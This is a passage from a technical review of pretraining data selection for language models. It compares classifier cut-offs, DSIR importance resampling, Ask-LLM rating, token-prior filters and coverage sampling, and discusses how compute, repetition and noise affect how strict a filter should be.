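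The division also produces some odd rejections. Seo and colleagues trained a fastText classifier on the DCLM recipe, with instructions, answers and popular explanations as the reference set and RefinedWeb as the web sample. The documents it scored at 0% included many well-written pages that read like news, such as a list of companies' donations during the Covid pandemic. News is common on the web and almost absent from collections of questions and answers, so its ratio is close to zero however good the writing is.

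At the other end of the ranking, many of the documents that scored 100% were nonsense. Seo and colleagues suggest that the reference set contained more code and mathematics than the web sample, and that the classifier was too small to tell real code from strings of symbols. They picked these examples from the extremes of the ranking, where errors are concentrated, so the examples don't show how often the classifier is wrong overall. However, a strict filter takes its documents from the top of the ranking, where these errors occur.

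### Drawing by the ratio: DSIR

A developer who knows r doesn't have to use a cut-off. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, proposed a method called DSIR that draws documents in proportion to the ratio. It has three steps:

1. Take all the single words and pairs of neighbouring words in a document, sort them into 10,000 buckets with a hash function, and count how many fall into each bucket.
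2. Estimate how often each bucket occurs in the reference set and in the pool. Multiply together the ratios of these two frequencies for every word and word pair in the document. The product is the document's weight, an estimate of r.
3. Draw documents without replacement, with probability proportional to their weights. This uses the same trick of adding random noise to scores that QuRating uses.

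The chance of drawing a type of text is its share of the pool multiplied by its weight, which is p_pool × p_ref/p_pool = p_ref. If the weights are right and the pool is large enough, the sample therefore has the same mixture as the reference set.

Xie and colleagues use coin flips to show how weighted sampling differs from a cut-off. The pool contains flips of a biased coin, 90% of them heads, and the goal is to select ten that look like flips of a fair coin. Each tail has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each head has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. A cut-off picks ten tails every time. Weighted sampling gave 44% heads on average from a pool of 100 flips, 47% from 200 and 50% from 500.

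The pool has to contain enough documents of each type to supply the mixture. In the invented pool, a sample that was 60% encyclopaedia articles could have at most 166 documents, because there are only 100 articles. With 400 places to fill, the weighted draw takes nearly all the articles, and they make up only a quarter of the selection. The draw also includes 94 shop pages, which the cut-off excludes altogether.

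The evidence that drawing passages by weight beats a cut-off on real text is fairly weak. Xie and colleagues selected 51 million short passages from The Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, papers and code, with Wikipedia and books as the reference set. They trained a small BERT-style model, which learns by filling in missing words, on each selection. Average accuracy on GLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tests, was 80.3% with random selection, 81.5% with a classifier and a cut-off, 81.4% with DSIR's weights and a cut-off, and 82.3% with drawing by DSIR's weights. About nine-tenths of the gain from drawing instead of using a cut-off on the same weights came from two of the eight tests, which were among the noisiest.

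The choice of reference set matters a great deal when text is selected to match it. In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues used DSIR to choose extra training text for an existing model, with each of eight classification tasks in turn as the reference. Using the worst reference for a task instead of the matching one lowered the F1 score by 6% on average, and by 30% on a task about biased news. Text selected to match computer-science papers transferred best to other subjects, while text matched to reviews transferred badly.

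Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how much a filter's selection changes when its reference text changes. Their filter discards the documents whose removal brings the pool's word frequencies closest to those of the reference text, which was initially the text of seven standard tests. When they replaced the seven tests with three others and reran the filter on FineWeb-Edu, keeping 20% each time, 55% of the selected documents changed. Models with 3.3 billion parameters trained on the second selection scored about 1.7 points below random selection on the original seven tests, but the selection aimed at the seven tests did nearly as well on the other three as the selection aimed at those three.

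### What a cut-off does to the reference set

Many developers think of a classifier filter as a way to find more text like the reference set. The density ratio shows that this is only partly true. If a filter keeps every document with r above some threshold τ, the selection is simply that part of the pool, and its mixture is

p_sel(x) = p_pool(x) / Z = p_ref(x) / (Z × r(x)) wherever r(x) ≥ τ, and 0 elsewhere

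Z is the share of the pool that passes the threshold. Compared with the reference set, the selection drops everything below the threshold and weights the rest by 1/r. In the invented example, forum posts go from 20% of the reference set to 50% of the selection, articles from 60% to 25%, and shop pages from 10% to 0%.

Nait Saada and colleagues describe this as giving more weight to reference documents that are far from the pool. That correctly describes what the threshold removes, but among the documents that pass, the formula gives the most weight to those just above the threshold, such as the forum posts here, and the least to the articles, which are the most distinctive. Nait Saada and colleagues also contrast the classifier with importance sampling, which they say ranks documents by p_ref alone. But DSIR, an importance sampling method, weights documents by the same ratio r as the classifier.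 The two methods differ in how they use the ratio, since DSIR draws documents at random according to their weights and the classifier applies a cut-off.

To test the idea, they trained models with 350 million parameters on 8 billion tokens each. They filtered the text from RedPajama-V2, a public web dataset of 32 trillion tokens, using five reference sets and various selection ratios. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier of two sets of school science questions. The exception was a reference set of mathematical web pages, for which very strict filtering lowered accuracy, perhaps because the selected text was too specialised.

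They also measured each model's loss on the reference set itself. For a model with unlimited capacity, this loss would be

loss on the reference set = H(p_ref) + KL(p_ref ‖ p_sel)

The entropy H is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and it is the same for every selection. The loss should therefore fall as the selection gets closer to the reference set, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL.

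For four of the five reference sets, moderate filtering lowered the loss and strict filtering raised it again. With OpenOrca, a set of instructions with answers written by a language model, and KnowledgePile, a set of web pages about academic subjects, the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filter at all. The models got better at science questions but worse at predicting the reference text used to define quality. Only when ARC-Easy was used as its own reference set did the loss fall steadily as filtering became stricter.

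The invented pool shows how a U shape can arise. The divergence from the reference set is 0.87 for the whole pool and falls to 0.41 when the filter keeps 500 documents, because most of the documents it removes are shop pages and garbled text. At 460 documents the divergence rises to 0.48. At 450 or fewer, no shop pages remain, so a tenth of the reference set has no counterpart in the selection and the divergence is infinite. Real models never give any text a probability of exactly zero, so their loss rises but stays finite. The weighted draw of 400 documents has a divergence of 0.28.

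Nait Saada and colleagues found the same pattern in a real reference set, KnowledgePile, which they sorted into ten equal groups by classifier score. As the filter got stricter, loss on the top group kept falling, while loss on the bottom group rose sharply. The bottom group looks most like ordinary web text, which a strict filter removes from the pool. The top groups were also closer to ARC-Easy in embedding space, which would explain why accuracy on that benchmark improved.

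They then compared the classifier with importance resampling, using CRISP instead of DSIR. CRISP groups the pool into clusters and samples from them to match the reference set. As expected, it gave a lower loss on the reference set. But with OpenOrca as the reference, the classifier led to better accuracy on the test questions, and CRISP did better only when the reference set was the test itself. Xie and colleagues found the reverse ranking on GLUE, but the two experiments used different types of model, pools and reference sets. The choice between resampling and a classifier cut-off may depend on whether the developer wants text that resembles the whole reference set or only its most distinctive part.

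In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues took the top 20% of the pool, as ranked by a classifier trained with OpenOrca, and used it as a new, much larger reference set to filter the pool again. A model trained on the top 1% from the second filter had an accuracy of 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for a model trained directly on the larger reference set. Part of the gain may come simply from selecting 1% of the pool rather than 20%.

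Stricter selection also had a drawback. Nait Saada and colleagues divided the pool into bands by classifier score, trained a model on each band, and tested every model on every band. Models trained on average bands predicted the top 5% better than a model trained on that 5%. If the score measured quality in general, one might instead expect models trained on higher bands to do well on all the lower ones. Nait Saada and colleagues suggest that the average bands may be more diverse, which fits the poor results that He and colleagues got from the top 100 billion tokens of a ranking.

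### Scores that reward style and length

A classifier can use any feature that separates the reference set from the pool, including features unrelated to quality. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether writing style is such a feature. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with three "educational value" classifiers, the one used to build FineWeb-Edu and two from Nvidia.

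| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| Nvidia, trained on Mixtral's ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| Nvidia, trained on Nemotron's ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 |

With a cut-off of 3, the classifiers admitted between 5% and just over 7% of rewritten pages whose originals had scored 2 or less. That is a lot, given that FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 9% of FineWeb. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also gave the rewritten pages higher average scores than the originals in all 26 subject areas that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tried, so the effect isn't limited to one topic.

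Not all of this is necessarily a mistake, because a rewrite that organises a muddled page may make it better training text, and other researchers rewrite web pages for that purpose. The rewriting model may also have added or lost information. But the experiment shows that a page can cross the cut-off without anyone deliberately adding knowledge to it, which implies that equally informative pages in a less formal style tend to stay out. Rewriting is also an easy way for people who want their text in a training set to get it past the filter.

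Part of the problem is the ratings that the classifiers copy. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three people rate each of 100 pages using the instructions FineWeb-Edu's makers gave Llama. The raters' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's, a large gap on a five-point scale with a cut-off at 3. The raters were master's students, and the researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

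A classifier can also score documents on their length instead of their quality. Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier trained to recognise OpenOrca, whose documents are shorter than those in RedPajama-V2, gave higher scores to shorter pages. The preference persisted when they changed which OpenOrca documents the classifier trained on, and disappeared only when the sample from the pool had similar lengths too. A classifier trained to recognise KnowledgePile had no such preference. Other reference sets made of short instructions and answers may well cause the same problem, and a developer can check by comparing the lengths of the selected documents with those in the pool.

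DSIR's formula gives it a length bias of its own. The logarithm of a document's weight is a sum with one term, ln(p_ref/p_pool), for each word and word pair. Averaged over the pool's text, this term is negative unless the reference and the pool have identical frequencies, so longer documents tend to get lower weights. If the average term is −0.1, a document with 200 terms has a log weight of about −20 and one with 2,000 terms about −200, which makes the short document e^180 times as likely to be selected. The random noise in the draw is tiny by comparison.

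DSIR selected mostly short documents when Kim and colleagues reran it on DCLM's web text. It used about 300 million documents to fill a budget of 70 billion tokens, or roughly 230 tokens per document. The documents that Kim and colleagues' own filter kept from the same pool averaged about 1,800 tokens. Xie and colleagues had avoided this problem by cutting all their text into 128-word passages before scoring it.

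On four tests outside the reference set, models trained on DSIR's short documents scored between 1.5 and 2.8 points below models trained on a random selection, in all four combinations of dataset and model size. When Kim and colleagues divided each document's log weight by its number of terms, accuracy on the seven reference tests rose to nearly the level of their own filter. Accuracy on the four outside tests stayed below random selection in each combination, though with only one training run apiece. So correcting for length removed one bias but not the bias toward the reference set.

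Selecting documents by meaning instead of by words also favored the reference tests. Kim and colleagues tried BETR, which selects documents whose embeddings are close to those of the test questions. It beat random selection on the seven reference tests but scored 3 to 5 points below it on average on the four others. Most of the loss came from LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a story passage, where accuracy dropped by 10 to 19 points.

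### Asking a question instead of measuring likelihood

Sachdeva and colleagues propose Ask-LLM, which prompts a language model to judge whether a document is informative. They argue that the added context and the different task change which documents score well, so the method avoids in-distribution bias even when the model is no bigger than the perplexity scorer. In a footnote, they add that Ask-LLM may incidentally improve coverage for this reason.

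The comparison is a good test of the first claim because the two methods used models of the same sizes and apparently with the same pre-training data. Ask-LLM's scorers were Flan-T5 models, which are T5 models with extra training on instructions. The two methods' rankings had almost no correlation, so Ask-LLM doesn't measure the density of the pool. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the question and how much from the instruction training.

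A correlation near zero shows only that the two scores differ, since a random number would also have no correlation with perplexity. The claim about coverage needs separate evidence, and Sachdeva and colleagues suggest it as a possibility but don't measure it. Their example pages partly support it. The largest scorer ranked the niche pages near the top but the page that reads like a song lyric near the bottom, probably because the prompt's criterion is usable knowledge. If it ranks most lyrics this low, a strict filter will remove nearly all of them.

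The rater also has preferences that come from its own training and the wording of the prompt. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's results suggest that language models can rate educational value more generously than people do, and the classifiers trained on such ratings give higher scores to encyclopaedic writing. Ask-LLM's prompt asks for a "well-formatted" text, which could favour the same style, though they didn't test Ask-LLM. In the invented pool, the pool scorer kept only shop pages and the rater kept none, so changing the score from likelihood to judgement replaced one gap in coverage with another.

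Prompting a model for scores has a practical advantage over using a reference set, because the developer can read and change the criteria in the prompt. The features that separate a reference set from the pool may become clear only after someone examines the selected data.

### Counting tokens in the pool

The prior-based filter of Seo and colleagues, mentioned earlier as a cheap substitute for perplexity, needs no reference set either. It uses only p(t), the share of all tokens in the pool that are the token t. Each document d gets two numbers:

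μ(d) = average of ln p(t) over the tokens in d
σ(d) = standard deviation of p(t) over the tokens in d

The filter discards the documents whose μ or σ is furthest from the pool's median. The reasoning, which comes from linguistics, is that well-formed sentences in any one language mix function words and content words in fairly steady proportions. Very frequent tokens are mostly function words such as "the" and "is", while less frequent ones mostly carry content. A page of line breaks has an extreme μ, and a bare list of nouns has an unusual σ. The token counts are easy to get, since those from a 1% sample of the corpus flagged nearly the same outliers as those from the whole.

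The filter uses no outside text, so it doesn't favour documents that resemble Wikipedia or question-and-answer pages. But like a pool scorer, it defines normal text by what is common in the pool. It avoids a pool scorer's worst result because it removes both extremes instead of keeping the easiest documents, and because near-copies gain nothing from their shared wording beyond a small effect on the token counts. It doesn't remove near-copies, however, and it can't detect nonsense that has a normal mixture of words.

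The filter's main drawback is that it can remove languages that make up a small share of the corpus. Seo and colleagues mixed Chinese Wikipedia articles into a mostly English corpus and flagged the 10% of documents with the most extreme values of μ. When the Chinese text was 1% of the size of the English corpus, the filter flagged nearly all of it. When the Chinese text was more than 20% of that size, the filter flagged about 10% of it, no more than chance. The filter flagged less of the Turkish text, which uses the Latin alphabet, as English does. It flagged 50% of the Turkish at a size of 1% and 24% at a size of 10%.

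They regard this as an advantage, because a model can't learn a language from a few scattered documents, and text it can't learn from is no better than noise. That may be true at the scale of their experiments, which used a corpus of about 6 billion tokens. But the filter's decisions depend on a language's share of the pool, not its amount of text. A language that makes up 1% of a trillion-token pool has 10 billion tokens, more than their entire corpus, and the filter would presumably still discard it.

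Rare words cause less trouble. Seo and colleagues inserted made-up technical terms into ordinary 512-token passages. With seven terms in a passage, 98% of the passages still had a μ in the middle half of the ranking, and with nine, 67% did. Wikipedia passages used the title of their own article only about once on average, so a page on an obscure subject should usually be kept.

Code and mathematics lie in between. Models with 1.5 billion parameters scored 13.2 on tests of symbolic problem solving when trained on unfiltered text, 11.1 after the prior-based filter and 7.9 after a perplexity filter. The perplexity scorer was also a pool scorer, since it had trained on a random sample of the same corpus, but its filter kept documents with mid-range scores.

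Seo and colleagues recovered about half of the prior-based filter's loss by adding code from GitHub to the text in which they counted tokens. The score on symbolic problems rose to 12.2, and the average over all the tests rose slightly. The change took only ten more minutes of computing, but it made the method less independent of outside text. The text a developer chooses to add acts as a reference set, and whatever the developer doesn't think to add remains at a disadvantage.

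## Deciding which criterion to favour for a given data budget

The developer of the invented corpus has always kept 400 of 1,000 documents. With a different budget, the best criterion might change. The choice depends on the share of the pool the developer keeps, how many times the model trains on the same text, and how much of the pool is rubbish.

### The 2024 comparison of samplers

Sachdeva and colleagues used 19 samplers to select data from C4, then trained T5 models with 60 million or 800 million parameters on the selections. T5 models use one network to read text and another to produce output. Each model trained on 524 billion tokens, counting repeats, which is about 14 passes through a 20% selection. The researchers then fine-tuned the models by training them further on particular tasks, and measured their performance on 111 tasks.

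Scores on 111 tasks have different scales, so they combined them into one number called over-scaling. It measures how far a selection moves a model towards the performance of the next larger size:

over-scaling = average over all tasks of 100 × (a − b) / (c − b)

Here b is the score of a model trained on all of C4, a is the score of a model of the same size trained on the selection, and c is the score of the next larger model trained on all of C4. A value of 0 means the selection was as good as the full dataset, and 100 means it helped as much as moving up a size. A weakness of the measure is that tasks on which the larger model barely helps can dominate the average. If the larger model is 2 points better on a task, losing 0.2 points counts as a loss of 10%, but if it is only 0.2 points better, the same drop counts as a loss of 100%.

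| Sampler | Share of C4 kept | Over-scaling, 60 million parameters | Over-scaling, 800 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-LLM | 20% | +4.2 | +33.0 |
| Density sampling | 20% | −2.1 | +2.8 |
| SSL prototypes | 25% | −8.0 | +0.2 |
| Random | 20% | −0.2 | −6.5 |
| SemDeDup | 25% | −4.5 | −20.5 |
| Perplexity filter | 20% | −7.8 | −32.7 |

Sachdeva and colleagues conclude that coverage sampling can match the full dataset, while rating documents with a language model can beat it. Ask-LLM was the only sampler in the table that beat the full dataset at both sizes. Density sampling beat random selection by 9 points at the larger size but lost to it at the smaller one. If its sample was as close to random as its density scores suggest, that gap may be little more than chance. The results for Ask-LLM, SemDeDup and the perplexity filter at the larger size are harder to attribute to chance.

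The individual scores are more mixed. With 800 million parameters, the Ask-LLM model beat the full-data model by 4.1 points on a group of question-answering tests and by 2.9 on MMLU. But random selection also gained 2.6 points on MMLU, and the Ask-LLM model did slightly worse than the full-data model on two groups of reasoning tests.

Coverage samplers did well when they kept roughly 25% to 50% of C4. Ask-LLM did best across the whole range of selection ratios, but Sachdeva and colleagues think the compute it needs is easiest to justify when a developer discards only the worst text or keeps only a small share.

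Most later language models are decoder models, which use a single network to predict the next token. The evidence from these models is less favourable to Ask-LLM. In the DCLM benchmark, it performed slightly worse than a perplexity filter and trailed a fastText classifier by a wider margin. When Ma and colleagues tested their version of density sampling on decoder models, it performed about as well as random selection.

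The T5 experiments are still partly relevant. The larger model trained on about 655 tokens per parameter, which was far more than usual in 2024, but Mohri and colleagues use a similar ratio of 600 in one of their projections, following the recent model DeepSeek V4. The results are most relevant to a developer training a small model on many passes over a fairly clean pool.

### What repetition costs a strict selection

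Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much repeated text is worth. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters, on subsets of C4 and fitted this formula to the results:

effective tokens = U + 15U × (1 − exp(−R/15))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of extra epochs, and 15 is a fitted constant. After four epochs, the repeated tokens are worth 91% of fresh ones on average. The total can never exceed 16U, however long training lasts. Chai and Xiong found a faster decline, with repeated tokens having lost half their value by four or five epochs in most of their models.

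If the formula holds for T5 models, the 524 billion training tokens were equivalent to about 504 billion fresh ones for the full C4 dataset and about 360 billion for a 20% selection. To match training on the full dataset, a sampler therefore had to choose text good enough to make up for a loss of nearly 30%. Random selection doesn't choose better text, which fits its result of −6.5 for the larger model. The smaller model, with one-thirteenth as many parameters, may not have been able to use the extra text.

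To see how this affects the choice in the invented corpus, suppose a document's language-model rating is its value the first time the model trains on it, and the formula gives the value of repeats. The value of a selection is then its average rating multiplied by its effective number of documents. The table compares four selections, each adding the next-best kind of document. The budget counts a document each time the model trains on it.

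| Training budget | Articles only (100) | Plus code (200) | Plus forum posts (450) | Plus shop pages (950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 335 | 315 | 253 | 162 |
| 2,000 | 1,060 | 1,243 | 1,162 | 795 |
| 10,000 | 1,438 | 2,469 | 3,521 | 3,100 |

With a budget of 400, the best choice is to train on the articles four times. With 2,000, it is worth adding the code, and with 10,000, the forum posts as well. The best selection gets broader as the budget grows, even though the calculation gives no credit for coverage. The calculation also overvalues the shop pages, because 500 near-copies are closer to one page repeated 500 times than to 500 different pages.

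Models that learn from images and captions also do better with strict filtering at small training budgets and looser filtering at large ones. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal and colleagues filtered a pool of 128 million image–caption pairs, keeping the 10% whose images and captions matched best. With a training budget of 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the filtered set beat the full pool by an average of 7.5 points over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million, when the model had seen the filtered set some 35 times, the full pool was better. With a budget of 32 million, keeping the top 10–20% worked best and keeping 40% worked worst, but at 640 million the order reversed.

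They model the error after n training examples as a × n^b + d, where b is negative and a more negative b means more useful data. Each repetition weakens b, so that after k repeats it is

b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is the number of repeats that halves it. Good data starts with a stronger b, but a strict filter leaves less of it, so it wears out sooner.

The figure of 35 epochs is not a guide for language models, which rarely train for anywhere near that long. The models in this study also learn differently, by comparing each image with many captions, so doubling the pool quadruples the number of possible comparisons. Goyal and colleagues warn that a larger pool could therefore postpone the point at which filtering stops helping.

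### How strictly to filter as compute grows

A larger budget may favour a looser filter even when the model never repeats any text. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) developed BETR, the method mentioned earlier that favours documents resembling test questions. They used it to rank web text that had already been through rule-based cleaning, and trained 53 models on each dataset, using between 6 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 operations. From these they estimated that the best share of the text to keep was 3% for a model trained with 10^20 operations and 30% for one trained with 10^23. They attribute the change to larger models benefiting more from diverse text.

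The 30% figure is an extrapolation, since 10^23 operations is more than ten times the largest run in that set. Two other comparisons in the paper support the direction of the trend. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens had an average accuracy about 6 points higher when it used the top 10% of the text by BETR score instead of unfiltered text. With 1.4 trillion tokens, the gain was 3.2 points. The top 10% contained about 2.4 trillion tokens, so neither model had to repeat any. The gain may have shrunk partly because scores rise more slowly as they get higher.

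Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the same trend with classifier filters but found no clear one once they allowed for noise. Their heading for these results is nevertheless "Optimal thresholds vary with compute". They suggest that the disagreement comes from the extrapolation in the BETR study.

The two studies may not conflict. The largest training run that Nait Saada and colleagues list, with 1.3 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, used about 9 × 10^20 operations. If the best share of data to keep rises steadily from 3% to 30% between 10^20 and 10^23 operations, it would be about 6% for that run. Noisy tests make it hard to tell 3% from 6%, and the two groups also ranked documents by different scores. On this evidence, a developer should expect to keep a larger share as compute grows, but can't read the right share from a published curve.

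Extending the curve further would be particularly risky. At the same rate, the best share would reach 100% at about 4 × 10^24 operations, about a hundredth of the 5 × 10^26 that Mohri and colleagues give for the largest pre-training runs. They estimate that filtering stops helping near 10^30 operations. However, they compared the raw crawl with RefinedWeb, which keeps 13% of it, whereas the BETR pool had already been filtered with the RefinedWeb rules.

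The estimate also implies roughly 40 passes over the whole crawl, since 10^30 operations at 600 tokens per parameter would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters on 10^16 tokens. In the experiments, larger pools needed more passes before unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb. With a 1-billion-parameter model, this took about one pass for a pool of 670 million tokens, three for 2 billion and ten for 10 billion. With an 80-million-parameter model, unfiltered text never overtook RefinedWeb on the largest pool.

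Together, these results suggest that strict quality selection suits small models and short training runs. The gains from quality-only subsets also faded in the joint-selection experiments of Fan, Xian and colleagues.

### How noisy the pool is

Filtering helps more when the data contains more low-quality or duplicated text. Muennighoff and colleagues tested two filters on 178 billion tokens of C4, training 4.2-billion-parameter models for 84 billion tokens, including repeats. One filter kept the 25% of the text with the lowest perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia. This left 44 billion tokens, which the model trained on almost twice. The other removed text that shared a 100-character passage with another document, which left 21 billion tokens to repeat four times.

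Perplexity filtering improved the average score on 19 language tasks, but deduplication didn't. Both filters helped more on OSCAR, a noisier web dataset. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend filtering only noisy data. For cleaner data, they suggest repeating the text and adding code. Code could make up half the training tokens without lowering scores on the language tasks.

Sachdeva and colleagues also kept the low-perplexity part of C4 but got a much worse result. This is probably mainly because they scored documents with a model trained on C4 itself, while Muennighoff and colleagues used one trained on other data. The T5 models that Sachdeva and colleagues trained also went through the selected data about 14 times, compared with twice for Muennighoff and colleagues. A perplexity filter can therefore be a good or a bad choice for the same pool.

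Larger models can tolerate more noise in their training data. Mohri and colleagues took 670 million tokens of Common Crawl and added either documents made of invented words, such as "hqovl" and "wesqae", or real web pages with their words in random order. Models with 15 million parameters did worse with either addition and never caught up with those trained without it. Models with 330 million parameters eventually did better with the shuffled pages than without them, even when there were several times as many shuffled tokens as normal ones.

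They suggest that a large model can tell junk from ordinary text and learn from each separately, while a small one confuses them. Even a shuffled page shows which words occur together, so "France" still appears near "Paris". The benefit did not extend to the first word of a document, where the model cannot tell whether the page will be shuffled.

The harder kind of noise is text that looks normal but is wrong. A model that often sees Copenhagen named as the capital of France will probably learn it. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages relevant to exam questions in four subjects, and had a language model judge whether each page supported the correct answer. Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by more than ten to one. That is reassuring about exam knowledge, but the search covered only a few subjects with distinctive keywords, so it provides little evidence about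 areas such as medical advice or politics.

For a small model or a raw crawl, the evidence favours putting quality first, though not by keeping only the very best pages. Nait Saada and colleagues recommend using a quality filter mainly to remove bad text at scale, and warn that small high-quality sets lack diversity.

### How difficulty scores fail at high pruning

Selecting by difficulty can fail badly even when the pool contains almost no low-quality data. In *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, using two common measures of difficulty. The forgetting score counts how often a network gets an image right during training and later gets it wrong. AUM is based on how much higher the network scores the image's label than the alternatives. With either measure, the usual practice is to keep the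 hardest images.

Removing the easiest 30% by forgetting score left an accuracy of 95.36%, about the same as with the full dataset. Removing 90% gave these results:

| Selection of 10% of the images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 79.04% |
| Hardest by forgetting score | 34.03% |
| Hardest by AUM | 28.06% |

Zheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to lost coverage. Easy images tend to lie in dense regions, because common kinds of image are usually easy to classify. A loose cut-off still leaves many easy images, but a strict one can remove every image from the dense regions.

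To measure this, they calculated the average distance from a test image to the nearest selected image, using a trained network's internal representations. A lower distance means better coverage. When they removed 30% of the images, the distance was 0.496 for random selection and 0.492 for the forgetting score. When they removed 90%, it was 0.589 for random selection, 0.631 for the forgetting score and 0.646 for AUM. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, an upper bound on the error on the full dataset shrinks as this kind of distance shrinks.

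Lost coverage may not be the whole explanation. The selected images were only 7–10% farther from the test images than a random selection was, yet accuracy fell by more than half. The hardest images in a dataset also include mislabelled and ambiguous ones, which make up most of a very strict selection. Zheng and colleagues address both problems by first discarding a share of the very hardest images, then dividing the remaining scores into bands of equal width and drawing the same number of images from each band where possible. This gave an accuracy of 85.7% with 10% of the images. Because the method changes two things at once, the result doesn't show which problem mattered more.

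### The crossover between easy examples and coverage

Easy examples may be a good choice for a very small budget. *Useful to Whom?* (Liu, Yin and Han, 2026) compared two ways of choosing a fixed number of images from each class of ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The easy-first method keeps the images that a network learns soonest. The coverage method, Herding, adds images one at a time so that their average features stay close to the class average. Easy-first was better for small budgets and Herding for large ones.

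The budget at which the two are equal, called the crossover, depended on the network trained on the images. Liu and colleagues trained different networks on the same sets of images, and the crossover was 57 images per class for a standard network and 85 for one twice as wide.

| Network | Method | Accuracy, 40 per class | Accuracy, 65 per class | Accuracy, 130 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | Easy-first | 27.1% | 33.7% | 42.7% |
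| Standard width | Herding | 23.3% | 35.2% | 48.0% |
| Standard width | Random | 19.2% | 30.4% | 43.7% |
| Double width | Easy-first | 26.0% | 31.4% | 41.5% |
| Double width | Herding | 19.9% | 28.2% | 43.6% |
| Double width | Random | 16.5% | 24.0% | 38.7% |

With 65 images per class, Herding works better for the standard network, but selecting easy images works better for the wider one. A developer who chose Herding after testing both methods on the standard network would lose about 3 points when training the wider one.

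The crossover doesn't depend on size alone. Enlarging the images without adding detail moved it from 85 to 57. In experiments on the full ImageNet dataset at its usual resolution, a fourfold change in width moved it by only a few images per class. For a Vision Transformer, a network built more like a language model, Herding performed best at every budget tested. These results count against reading the theory of Sorscher and colleagues as a fixed rule about the number of examples per parameter.

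### What carries over from images to text

The numbers from these image experiments don't apply to web text. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet predicts one label per image, so it only has to find the boundaries between classes. A language model has to predict every token, so it has no single boundary for a hard example to sharpen. The image classes are also roughly equal in size, whereas web text has no labels and contains much more of some kinds of text than others, so "57 images per class" has no equivalent.

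With a tiny budget, keeping the easiest examples is sensible for photographs but can be a terrible choice for a raw web crawl. An easy photograph of a dog is a clear picture of a dog and therefore a good example, whereas an easy web page may be the five-hundredth copy of a shop template. This happened when the pool scorer selected 400 shop pages.

A strict cut-off is also risky for text, where Wettig and colleagues and He and colleagues both found that the narrowest selections did worst. The best balance between quality and coverage probably depends on the model too, as experiments on language models of different sizes suggest. Tests on a small model can therefore rule out a bad sampler, but they are weaker evidence about the best selection ratio for a large model.

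### A fine-tuning study in which random selection did better

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) found in *Rethinking Data Selection* that selecting data by difficulty score often did worse than random selection for language models too. They studied fine-tuning rather than pre-training, using question-answer datasets to further train Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, which had already been trained on trillions of tokens.

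One study adapted five difficulty scores, including perplexity, and kept the hardest 1% to 75% of the examples in three question-answering datasets. Random selection was usually competitive and often the best. The score that worked best also varied between datasets, so a developer would have had to try several to find it.

They then measured how well each selection matched the full dataset by grouping the examples into clusters and comparing each cluster's share of the selection with its share of the full set. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two mixtures are identical. Random selection always had the lowest divergence. Across methods and selection sizes, the correlation between divergence and accuracy was between −0.71 and −0.90.

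That correlation probably overstates the importance of coverage. Larger selections tend to match the full set better and give higher accuracy, whatever the method. Random selection also reproduces the original mixture on average, so it is almost bound to do well on this measure. Pandia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown coverage causes the better results.

The more direct test used a sampler that divides the data into as many clusters as there are examples to select, then takes one from each. On the three question-answering datasets, it did about as well as random selection. It did better on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a mixture covering many subjects and kinds of task. With 5% of the examples, it scored 62.6% on MMLU, compared with 61.2% for random selection and 62.2% for all the data. On a Python coding test, it beat random selection by 2.7 points with 25% of the examples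 but trailed it by 4.7 points with 5%, and neither method came close to the score from training on all the data. Choosing the hardest example in each cluster instead of a random one did not improve the results.

This fits the idea that coverage sampling is most useful for an uneven mixture, such as a web crawl. But fine-tuning data is much cleaner than a crawl, and a model that can already write English doesn't need to learn it from the selected data. Pandia and colleagues leave open whether selecting for coverage would beat selecting for difficulty in pre-training.

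### Why random selection is hard to beat

Random selection keeps the same fraction of every kind of text on average, so it has no preference for a style, subject or length. It can still miss a rare kind by chance. If the selection ratio is r and the pool has n documents of some kind, the probability of missing them all is about

(1 − r)^n

A random 1% sample misses a kind of text with 100 documents 37% of the time, but a kind with 1,000 documents only about 0.004% of the time. A large crawl has thousands of pages of most kinds of text, so even a small random sample contains nearly all of those kinds. Coverage samplers can improve the proportions, but they have few missing kinds to add.

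A score has to be accurate enough to make up for the bias it introduces. Sachdeva and colleagues cite a test of 15 selection methods for image models in which only three beat random selection. Random selection also takes almost no compute, while a sampler's gains have to justify the compute used to score or embed the pool.

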